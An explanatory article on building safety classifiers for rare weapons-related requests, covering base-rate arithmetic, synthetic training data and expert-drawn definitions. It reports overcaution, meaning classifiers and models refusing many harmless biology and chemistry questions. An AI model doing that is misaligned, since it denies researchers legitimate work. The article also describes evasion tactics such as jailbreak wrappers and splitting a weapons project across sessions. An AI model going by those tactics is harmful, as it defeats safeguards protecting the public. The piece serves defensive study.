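# Training safety classifiers for rare, catastrophic requests

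## What safety classifiers do and why rare categories are hard

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a message or conversation is to belong to a prohibited category. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run safety classifiers alongside their public large language models to keep people from using the models for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or for severe cyberattacks. The companies also train the language models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get around this training. The classifier is a separate check that does not rely on the language model's refusal.

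Most classifiers learn from many real examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from millions of spam messages. Requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon are far scarcer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, reports that the company tested its classifiers partly on synthetic examples to cover behavior it had not observed in production.

### Where a classifier sits and what follows a flag

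A language model replies to a user's prompt a few characters at a time. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the reply. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one of each with Claude, the company's language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced that pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless without the prompt. The exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in batches while the model is still writing.

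The prompt that a classifier checks includes more than what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for customers, says the checks also cover files, web search results, the model's memory of earlier chats and content from connected services. Text that the user never wrote can therefore trigger a flag.

The classifier runs on every exchange, so the amount of compute it uses matters a great deal. Linear probes use the least because they work on the protected model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes to produce its answer. Companies often arrange classifiers in a cascade, where a fast one screens everything and passes suspicious items to a slower, more accurate one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a design that pairs a probe with a language model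 and uses two thresholds to decide which cases go to the language model. OpenAI runs a fast classifier to pick out conversations touching on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and then a reasoning model that classifies the reply using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

Blocking is only one possible response to a flag. Anthropic often re-runs the request on a weaker model. For example, if a virology question sent to Claude Opus 5.5 is flagged, Opus 5 answers it and the user is notified. OpenAI also looks at the account behind the flags. If the account passes a set level of risk, OpenAI can send it to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer, and may then restrict or ban it. A mistaken flag may therefore lead to a slightly worse answer or contribute to a user losing their account.

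### The measures, and an example

Examples that belong to the prohibited category are positives, and all others are negatives. The classifier gives each exchange a score, and the system flags exchanges that score above a threshold the company chooses. A lower threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives.

A hypothetical service handles 100 million exchanges a day, 10 of which are dangerous. Its classifier flags 95% of the dangerous exchanges and 0.05% of the others.

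| Measure | Definition | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all traffic that is truly positive | 10 in 100 million, or 0.00001% |
| Recall | Share of true positives that the classifier flags | 95% |
| False-positive rate | Share of negatives that the classifier flags | 0.05% |
| Flag rate | Share of all traffic that the classifier flags | 0.05001% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly positive | 0.019%, or about 1 in 5,300 |

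The traffic and the ten dangerous exchanges are assumptions. The performance figures are close to published ones, which come from different systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, both on a test set that OpenAI built to be difficult. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's production traffic.

In the example the classifier makes 9.5 catches a day on average and about 50,000 false flags. Precision follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an exchange is dangerous once the classifier has flagged it:

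P(dangerous | flag) = P(flag | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(flag)

On the right-hand side, P(flag | dangerous) is the recall and P(dangerous) is the base rate. P(flag) is the flag rate, and it has two parts: flags on positives (recall × base rate) and flags on negatives (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)). Hence:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

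With the example's numbers this is 0.000000095 ÷ 0.000500095, or about 0.00019.

Almost all flags are false positives, so better recall barely improves precision. A classifier that caught all ten dangerous exchanges would still be right only once in about 5,000 flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 5,000, to roughly one in ten million.

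The base rate, on the other hand, has a large effect on precision. If the same service received 1,000 dangerous exchanges a day, precision would be 1.9%, and with 100,000 it would be 66%. On a test set that is half positives and half negatives, it would be 99.95%. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of phishing websites, points out that precision depends on the base rate, while a fixed model's recall and false-positive rate do not. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-moderation service, warns against using precision on a balanced test set as a guide to deployment. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring AI agents, instead computes precision at an assumed base rate. Since companies rarely know the true base rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. It also recommends measuring the false-positive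 rate on the deployment's own harmless traffic. This matters for safety classifiers too, because a service used mainly by virologists will produce more false flags than one used mainly for recipes.

### The base-rate fallacy

The argument comes from computer security, where Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to systems that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson gives the example of a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few sick people.

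Axelsson then assumed a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 was evidence of an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two alarms in three to be real. He reviewed published results for other detectors and found that several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than that, although a few came close. He concluded that the difficulty of suppressing false alarms, rather than of recognizing intrusions, limits how well such a system performs. The base rate in the invented AI service is 200 times lower than in his example.

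Drawing on research in power stations and factories, Axelsson argued that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false, though he acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on security staff. An AI company's system, however, can respond to a flag with no human involved. Fifty thousand mistaken refusals in 100 million exchanges is one in 2,000, which a company might well accept. Sending the same flags to human reviewers, at five minutes each, would occupy more than 500 people working eight-hour days, and they would find nine or ten real cases. Banning an account on a single flag would be worse still, because thousands of innocent users would be banned for each attacker.

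*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security: acting on every alarm is expensive, and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. One way to ease the problem is to use a cascade, which raises the base rate among the items that get the closer check. In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. If the first stage passes on nearly all the dangerous exchanges, they are about ten times as common in the second stage as in the traffic as a whole. The harmless exchanges that remain are also the ones that look most like attacks, so each is harder for the second classifier to classify correctly. Reviewing accounts with repeated flags also raises the base rate among the items checked.

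### Training, testing and alarms

Rarity makes training harder because a classifier needs labeled examples. A person reading the invented service's traffic at random would come across one positive in every ten million exchanges, on average, and would then have to recognize it. Developers therefore write or generate most of their positives, so the classifier learns the kinds of request they thought of and may miss others. Axelsson recounts that in tests of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

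Rarity makes recall much harder to measure than the false-positive rate. Practically all real traffic is negative, so a company can run the classifier in shadow deployment, recording its decisions on live traffic without acting on them, and use the flag rate as a close estimate of the false-positive rate. The flag rate is almost useless for estimating recall, because a classifier that missed every dangerous exchange in the example would raise about 50,000 flags a day, and one that caught them all would raise about 50,010. A random sample does not help either, because a million exchanges would contain, on average, only 0.1 positives.

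Developers therefore measure recall on test sets they build themselves. OpenAI used borderline or plausibly high-risk cases derived from production, conversations from its own investigations, and synthetic examples, and experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the material. The 94.8% for biology is the share of those examples that the system flagged. The system would flag the same share of real attackers' requests only if the examples resemble those requests, and there are too few known attackers to check whether they do.

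False alarms also make it harder to find new training examples. Flagged exchanges are the obvious place to look, but in the hypothetical service 99.98% of them are harmless. They also don't include the dangerous exchanges that the classifier misses, about one every two days.

### Why accuracy is useless here

Accuracy, the most familiar score for a classifier, is the share of all decisions that are correct. The invented service's classifier has an accuracy of 99.95%. A program that never flags anything would miss all ten dangerous exchanges but still score higher, at 99.99999%, because those would be its only errors.

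The problem also affects comparisons between serious designs. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared detectors that reason in writing before they decide with detectors that answer immediately. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate, it reduced one fine-tuned safety classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the version that caught about a third as many harmful items at that threshold. Even a 1% false-positive rate is lenient, since it would mean a million false flags a day in the invented service.

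### What a miss costs

A classifier that raises about 5,300 false flags for each catch can still be worth using, because a miss may do so much more harm than a false flag. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a mistaken refusal costs the user one dollar in time and annoyance, that a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage, and that answering one dangerous exchange raises the chance of such an attack by one in a million. The expected harm from answering is then $100,000. Each day the classifier prevents $950,000 of expected harm, while its false flags cost users $50,000.

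The same reasoning applies to a single exchange. Flagging it is worthwhile when the probability that it is dangerous times the resulting harm exceeds the probability that it is innocent times the harm of a mistaken refusal. With these figures, that is true of any exchange with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, so it makes sense to flag some exchanges that are almost certainly innocent.

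The response to a flag also matters. If a human reviewed every flag at $20 each, the reviews would cost $1 million a day, slightly more than the harm averted. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same point about fraud, where calling a customer back before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can.

The one-in-a-million figure is the weak part of the calculation, because nobody can measure probabilities this small. If the true figure were below about one in 19 million, the false flags would cost more than the harm the classifier prevented. A blocked attacker may also rephrase the request or look elsewhere, so a catch may avert less than the full harm. False flags fall disproportionately on biologists and security professionals, for whom repeated refusals cost much more than a dollar and may hold up work on vaccines or software repairs.

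Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more carefully written rules, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic found that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, where an answer could serve legitimate work or an attack. If so, most of the earlier blocks had added little protection. Anthropic still deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. It calls these a safety margin in its description of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and says it made the margin larger than for earlier models.

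### Few requests, or disguised ones

The example treats its ten dangerous exchanges as alike. Some dangerous requests are rare because hardly anyone wants to make them, while others only seem rare because the people who make them hide what they are doing. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous biological tasks look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group concealed its goals and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session showed its full intent. These were conventional weapons, but the same methods would also work for other dangerous requests. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through.

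Disguised requests lower the classifier's recall in a way that the company cannot see. Suppose the invented service receives ten disguised requests in addition to its ten plain ones, and the classifier catches only a fifth of the disguised ones. It then catches 11.5 of the 20, so its real recall is 57.5%. Recall measured on a test set of plain requests would still be 95%, and the flag rate would still be 0.05%.

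More examples of plainly dangerous requests would help a classifier catch others like them, but would do little for a dangerous request that reads exactly like a legitimate scientist's question, because no classifier can distinguish the two from that exchange alone. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the dangerous request would mean flagging the scientist too. Any evidence of the difference would be in the account's other sessions or in who the user is. Axelsson raised a version of this problem in 2000, when he asked how much data a detector must examine before one can say that it has missed an intrusion. For an AI company, the answer depends partly on whether it counts a harmless-looking fragment of a dangerous project as a positive.

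## Defining the dangerous category with experts who cannot share examples

Because there are so few real requests to learn from, someone has to write a definition of what counts as dangerous. People or language models then use that definition to write the training examples and label the test examples. If the definition omits a kind of request, the training and test examples will omit it too, so the classifier can miss every request of that kind and still score well.

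### Topic, intent and detail

A topic is the easiest definition to apply. The fast classifier in OpenAI's two-stage system only has to detect whether a conversation is about biology. *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report OpenAI published with that product in July 2025, gives the classifier's recall as 96.0% and its precision as 73.7%. Precision can be that high because biology is a common subject. But blocking the whole subject would shut out students and doctors, so OpenAI uses the topic only to choose which conversations get a closer look.

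Intent is closer to what makes a request objectionable, but the text often does not reveal it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark for dual-use requests, groups its prompts into sets of three on the same topic: one benign, one malicious, and one that could plausibly serve either purpose. A definition based on intent would also favor anyone who claims a good purpose.

Anthropic and OpenAI both define their biological categories largely by what an answer would help someone do, which depends on how detailed the answer is. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes answering dual-use questions while leaving out the detail a novice would need for misuse. A question about how vaccines are made could get a school textbook paragraph or a laboratory protocol, and a classifier that reads only the question cannot determine which one the model will write.

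Some detailed answers are dangerous in the wrong hands but necessary for legitimate research. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, divides 542 prompts into a narrow set that models should refuse for all general users, a dual-use set that verified researchers should be able to use, and a broad set that models should always answer. The correct label for a dual-use prompt therefore depends on who is asking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, the company trained that model so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users already flagged as potentially high risk.

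### Who draws the boundary

AI companies define the dangerous category themselves, with outside advice. For its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic consulted the professional services firm Deloitte and SecureBio, and drew on a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company decided to concentrate on people with basic scientific training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, and against approaches to such weapons that it did not focus on. Any recall figure for a classifier built this way covers only the threats its developer chose.

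Models from different developers behave very differently on the same requests. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) wrote benign, borderline and dual-use versions of the same biology tasks and tested 19 leading models on them. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some of that spread must come from weak safeguards rather than different definitions of what is dangerous. A higher refusal rate also did not mean that a model was better at separating the dual-use versions from the benign ones. Grok 4.20 separated them best but ranked only seventh for refusals overall.

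Marshall and colleagues found a similar spread. Their experts wanted models to refuse 398 of the prompts to general users, but only 10 of those were reliably refused by all 52 models tested. Most models always answered prompts on one theme in the most dangerous set, a theme the researchers leave unnamed for safety. Even the four Claude models that refused the most prompts overall answered up to 83% of the prompts on that theme. The developers may have considered the theme and decided to allow it, or their safeguards may have missed it. An outside tester sees the same result either way, and so can mistake a disagreement about the definition for low recall.

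### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because US law restricts what experts may share, even when the information comes from public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay from Princeton University's technology policy center (CITP), describes how an undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. An expert who writes a realistic example of a dangerous answer may therefore create a document that the AI company is not allowed to have.

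Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, built a classifier under these limits. NNSA staff began red teaming Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that they worked in a top secret environment. After a year, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote this list of risk indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier.

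Ideally, Anthropic and NNSA would have tested the classifier on real conversations labeled by weapons experts, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they used synthetic prompts. Anthropic started from example prompts that NNSA could provide and generated hundreds of concerning and harmless ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. The agency's experts checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

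Both sides could look at these prompts because they contained no users' words and no classified information. For the same reason, the test lacked each side's best evidence, which was Anthropic's knowledge of how people write to Claude and NNSA's knowledge of what a real weapons program would need to ask.

### Results and deployment

In the test that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the classifier had a recall of 94.8% and no false positives, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These numbers also show roughly what the test contained. Misses were the only errors, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong were the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones that it missed:

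share of harmful prompts = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%

If the test had 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Eighty harmless prompts are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would flag far too many for a large service, but it would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 prompts. Anthropic nevertheless took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

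The recall figure has a different weakness, which is that the classifier and the test prompts both came from material NNSA supplied. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. The test could show whether the classifier had learned NNSA's description of a dangerous conversation, but not whether that description covered what a real proliferator would ask. Outsiders cannot check the coverage because they do not know what NNSA had to leave off the list.

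Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these errors with hierarchical summarization, an additional step that reviews many flagged conversations together. Reviewing them as a group made it clear that they were about current affairs. Anthropic acknowledged that the exchanges in its synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while real conversations were often ambiguous.

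The classifier also caught some Anthropic red teamers who were sending deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because the red teamers had not designed their prompts around the classifier. But someone concealing a weapons project would try not to look concerning. Anthropic said that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but in its announcement it did not give the flag rate, the number of catches or the number of red-team prompts that got through. The evidence supports only the claim that the classifier recognizes open requests of the kind NNSA described, and its recall on disguised requests is unknown.

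Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reports that she called Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argued that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Phillips's student project is a reason to doubt this, since the government thought a design assembled from public information was sensitive enough to classify. But Khlaaf's argument does identify a gap in the published results, which show only whether the classifier recognizes a request, not how much Claude's answer would have helped.

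A definition that depends on a government agency needs that agency to keep it current. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy, NNSA's parent department, was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would lose the experts who could tell whether the indicators were out of date. Anthropic had planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could work with NNSA in the same way, and the forum now lists a nuclear workstream.

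### Indicators, constitutions and graded taxonomies

A list of indicators is valuable because experts can share it without revealing the secrets that the indicators point to. However, harmless conversations can show the same signs, as the Middle East flags may illustrate. Engineers who do not know why an indicator is on the list will also find it hard to judge an unusual case.

A constitution describes the categories themselves. The chemical-weapons example in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* lists acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals as harmful, and explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals as harmless. Without the harmless list, a classifier tends to treat the whole subject as forbidden. Anyone can read the rules to see what the classifier is supposed to do, and the company can change them when it notices a new threat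 or too many false flags, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology rules. A language model then writes the training examples, filling in the specifics that the rules leave out. This works less well for nuclear weapons, where the model may get the specifics wrong and the people who could correct it may not be free to do so.

OpenAI's biological taxonomy divides requests into levels, each with a different response. In July 2025 the company was still building the program for vetted users listed in the last column.

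| Level | What it covers | Response to ordinary users | Planned response to vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with weapons processes that is unlikely to have a legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would meaningfully advance work on a self-replicating biological agent, including work on vaccines | General answer only | Detailed answer |
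| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Answer | Answer |

Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares the levels to a traffic light. The levels let OpenAI treat a vaccine researcher differently from someone asking for a weapon, which a single category of forbidden biology cannot do. OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train the model's refusals, build the monitor that checks its replies and find accounts for human review, so if the taxonomy puts something at the wrong level, all of these safeguards may make the same mistake. The taxonomy also needs two boundaries, while a simple ban needs one, and the boundary between high-risk and low-risk biology depends on the phrase "meaningfully uplifting", which experts can read differently.

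### Disagreement over labels

OpenAI acknowledges that its policy may conflict with expert assessments because experts do not fully agree about dual-use technologies. It says this may let some high-risk content through, though it thinks refusing harmless questions is the more likely error. Its July 2025 monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard test set, which included borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biology experts had labeled these cases and then compared them to make their standards consistent. A different group of experts might therefore have labeled some of the cases counted as errors the same way the monitor did.

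Good overall agreement can hide this problem. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark that grades how much harmful detail a model's biomedical answers disclose, reports strong agreement between the people who applied its four-level scale. They had a Cohen's kappa of 0.932, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

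If the four levels were equally common, chance agreement would be 25% and this kappa would mean the annotators agreed on about 95% of answers. If a fifth of the answers lay near the boundary that matters most and all the disagreements were among them, the annotators would have disagreed on about a quarter of those borderline answers. In *BioDisclose*, the most consequential errors did occur at such a boundary, between answers that only sound expert and answers that would materially help someone.

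Disagreement between experts limits how precisely recall can be measured. Suppose one expert labels 1,000 test exchanges as positive, and a second, equally qualified expert would call 50 of them harmless. A classifier that matched the second expert's judgment perfectly would have a measured recall of only 95%. Further training might raise the figure to 99%, but the classifier would be learning the first expert's opinions, and nobody could say whether it had become better at stopping attacks until the company settled which expert was right.

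Test designers can avoid the problem by keeping only the examples on which experts agree. Marshall and colleagues required consensus among their reviewers before adding a prompt to the benchmark. Consensus makes the labels more trustworthy, but the test then provides little information about the requests that experts dispute, and mistakes tend to cluster near the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused nearly a quarter of the prompts that the experts wanted answered, mostly harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

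When positives are very rare, mislabeled examples can outnumber them even if reviewers seldom make mistakes. The invented service in the previous section raises about 50,000 false flags a day and catches nine or ten dangerous exchanges. If human reviewers wrongly confirmed one false flag in 1,000, they would add 50 mistaken positives a day. More than four in five of the confirmed positives would then be harmless, and a classifier trained on them would learn to flag more harmless exchanges of the same kind.

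## Generating synthetic examples

A classifier can use a definition only after someone turns it into examples. For catastrophic categories, a language model usually writes most of them. This is fast, and each example has an intended label because the developer asked for either a harmful or a harmless one. But it is hard to know how closely these synthetic requests resemble the ones an attacker would send.

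### From rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes Anthropic's method. The company's chemical-weapons constitution classes ordinary chemistry as harmless, along with everyday requests, such as writing a movie review, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing. Phishing is included because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical-weapons requests and should not learn to flag everything that sounds criminal.

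A language model then writes queries that cover the rules, and writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary chat model would refuse much of this work, so Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Even this model sometimes refuses. A refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful, so another language model filters out refusals. Sharma and colleagues call it crucial to remove both refusals and off-topic answers.

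Anthropic then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, and wrapping requests in known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. The changes are supposed to preserve the meaning, but a paraphrase can turn a dangerous question into a harmless one. So when Anthropic built its test set, it compared the answers to each altered prompt with the answers to the original, and dropped altered prompts whose answers no longer overlapped enough.

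These transformations add far more new wordings than new ideas. A thousand queries, each written in ten languages and ten styles, make 100,000 examples but still cover only a thousand different requests.

Finally, Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text that it collected from contractors rather than from its users. An earlier system also trained on attacks that a model had invented. Anthropic left these out of the chemical-weapons classifier because the supposedly harmless examples among them were too close to the harmful rules to label reliably.

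### Which parts of the method matter

Sharma and colleagues tested the method with ablations, in which they removed one component and retrained the classifier. They measured robustness as the share of test attacks that the classifier catches while staying within a limit on false positives. Adding the data written from the harmless rules raised robustness by over 40%, even though the training set already included the pool of ordinary text.

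Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch harmful requests because the developer has to limit false positives. If the classifier gives high scores to many innocent chemistry questions, the developer has to set the threshold above those scores, and attacks with middling scores get through. Harmless examples teach the classifier to score innocent questions lower, so the developer can lower the threshold and catch more of those attacks.

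Another possible reason to include the harmless rules is that the same model then writes both harmful and harmless prompts. Without them, nearly all the model-written prompts in the training set are harmful, while the harmless prompts come from people. A classifier could do well in training just by recognizing a language model's writing style. It would then be poor at judging real traffic, where people write both kinds.

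Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of transformation generally improved recall at a fixed false-positive limit. Larger input classifiers also lost less recall on attacks that used unfamiliar transformations. Classifiers built from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, did better than those built from a helpful-only model or a model with safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model a broad concept of harm, for example that any discussion of explosives is bad, and that this conflicts with the classifier's narrower rules.

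With the classifiers in place, the system blocked over 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The attempts used techniques that were absent from the training transformations, but all of them were disguised versions of the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifiers can detect harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises, but much weaker evidence that they would detect an unfamiliar question.

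### False positives and hard negatives

The harmless conversations in the evaluation were more realistic. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude's production traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. But most of those users were not asking about chemistry. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

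The false-positive rate also rose with the difficulty of the question. It was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions written by specialists. A classifier like this would wrongly flag professional chemists' questions much more often than the general public's.

Sharma and colleagues think the classifier was not capable enough to understand the harder questions, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The rules may also have contributed. Most of the chemistry on the harmless list covers school lessons, household products and general science, so the generator probably wrote few advanced questions labeled harmless. If so, listing more advanced topics would help even without a larger classifier. Early experiments at Anthropic support this. Retraining with new harmless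 categories, chosen from what an earlier version had wrongly blocked, reduced false positives.

The most useful additions are hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. In *Granite Guardian*, a paper on IBM's family of safety classifiers, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) asked language models to write requests that sound alarming but are innocent, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. The requests covered ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about historical events.

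*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier from Astroware AI, applies the idea much more systematically. Its developers adapted Anthropic's method and divided 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary but change the intent or framing. They also included both harmful and harmless examples in all 46 languages. If they had translated only the harmful examples, a classifier could have learned to treat any request in Polish as suspicious.

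Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. Its developers report that this was the best balance among the open classifiers they compared. These scores reflect the whole design, so they do not show how much the twins contributed. The benchmarks also cover general harms such as toxic language, where stated intent often does decide whether a request is acceptable.

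Harmless twins that differ from the harmful examples in framing could backfire for biological weapons. HaloGuard's harmless versions use educational, journalistic, defensive and clinical settings. A classifier trained on them might learn to treat a request as safe because it mentions a classroom, which an attacker can easily do. When the category depends on what an answer would help someone do, a better twin keeps the framing and changes the level of detail, for instance by asking how vaccines work in general instead of for a laboratory protocol. Such pairs are harder to write because someone has to know how much detail makes a request harmful.

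### What happened when OpenAI tested on real traffic

OpenAI had already used synthetic data for a moderation classifier covering hate, violence, sexual content, harassment and self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) evaluates the classifier on production traffic. Content in these categories was rare, but common enough for the researchers to compare synthetic examples with real ones.

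Markov and colleagues had almost no starting data for self-harm or graphic violence, so they asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to write examples. Their template had slots for details such as the narrator, the type of text and the quality of the writing, which they filled at random to keep the examples from sounding alike. For sub-categories that still had too few examples, they used few-shot generation, showing the model several existing examples and asking for more. People then labeled the results. The researchers describe the resulting improvement as "nontrivial".

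A separate set of 69,000 curated examples addressed a bias in earlier versions of the classifier, which had treated the mere mention of some demographic groups as hateful. The researchers wrote templates that attached the same insult either to a group of people or to an object such as a blanket, so that the classifier could not rely on the insult or the group's name alone. Average precision on hateful content, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that scores items at random gets roughly the base rate.

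Simply adding synthetic data made the classifier worse. The researchers generated two synthetic examples for every labeled training example and assumed, without checking, that each one matched the label they had asked for. They suspected that wrong labels caused the decline. Earlier studies that found a benefit from synthetic data had mostly started with only a handful of labeled examples, so their classifiers were weaker to begin with and bad data could do less harm.

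The researchers also trained classifiers on three successively larger datasets and compared their average precision on production traffic:

| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labeled production examples | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

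Real examples helped far more than synthetic ones. On self-harm, the synthetic data added 0.023 to the score and the production data added 0.535. On graphic violence, the synthetic data lowered the score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to synthetic data, because many of the 69,000 examples targeted the bias in hate detection, and GPT-3 was a much weaker writer than current models. Still, it directly measures the gap between synthetic and real requests. A company training a classifier for requests about biological weapons cannot add 60,000 real examples, so it has to make do with synthetic data.

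Anthropic's method improves on this by replacing the templates with detailed rules, using a helpful-only model that can write examples other models would refuse to write, and filtering out many of the failures. More synthetic data also improved Anthropic's classifiers, whereas it had made OpenAI's worse. The two findings are compatible, since Anthropic's filters removed some of the noise and Anthropic had no large set of real positives that the remaining noise could degrade. But Anthropic tested on attacks it had put together itself, while OpenAI tested on real traffic, so more synthetic data might not help as much against real attackers.

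### A rare animal that was not really rare

Wildlife researchers have the same problem with endangered species, which automatic cameras seldom photograph. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on about 13,500 images, only 44 of which showed deer, then added computer-generated deer to the training set. They tested it on real photographs from cameras in new places.

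With 100,000 simulated images, the error rate on deer fell by 39%, and the classifier did almost as well as before on other animals. With 1.4 million, the error rate on deer fell by 88%, but the average error rate on other animals rose by 13% because the classifier had become too likely to predict deer. Training a safety classifier on too many synthetic positives could likewise cause more false positives.

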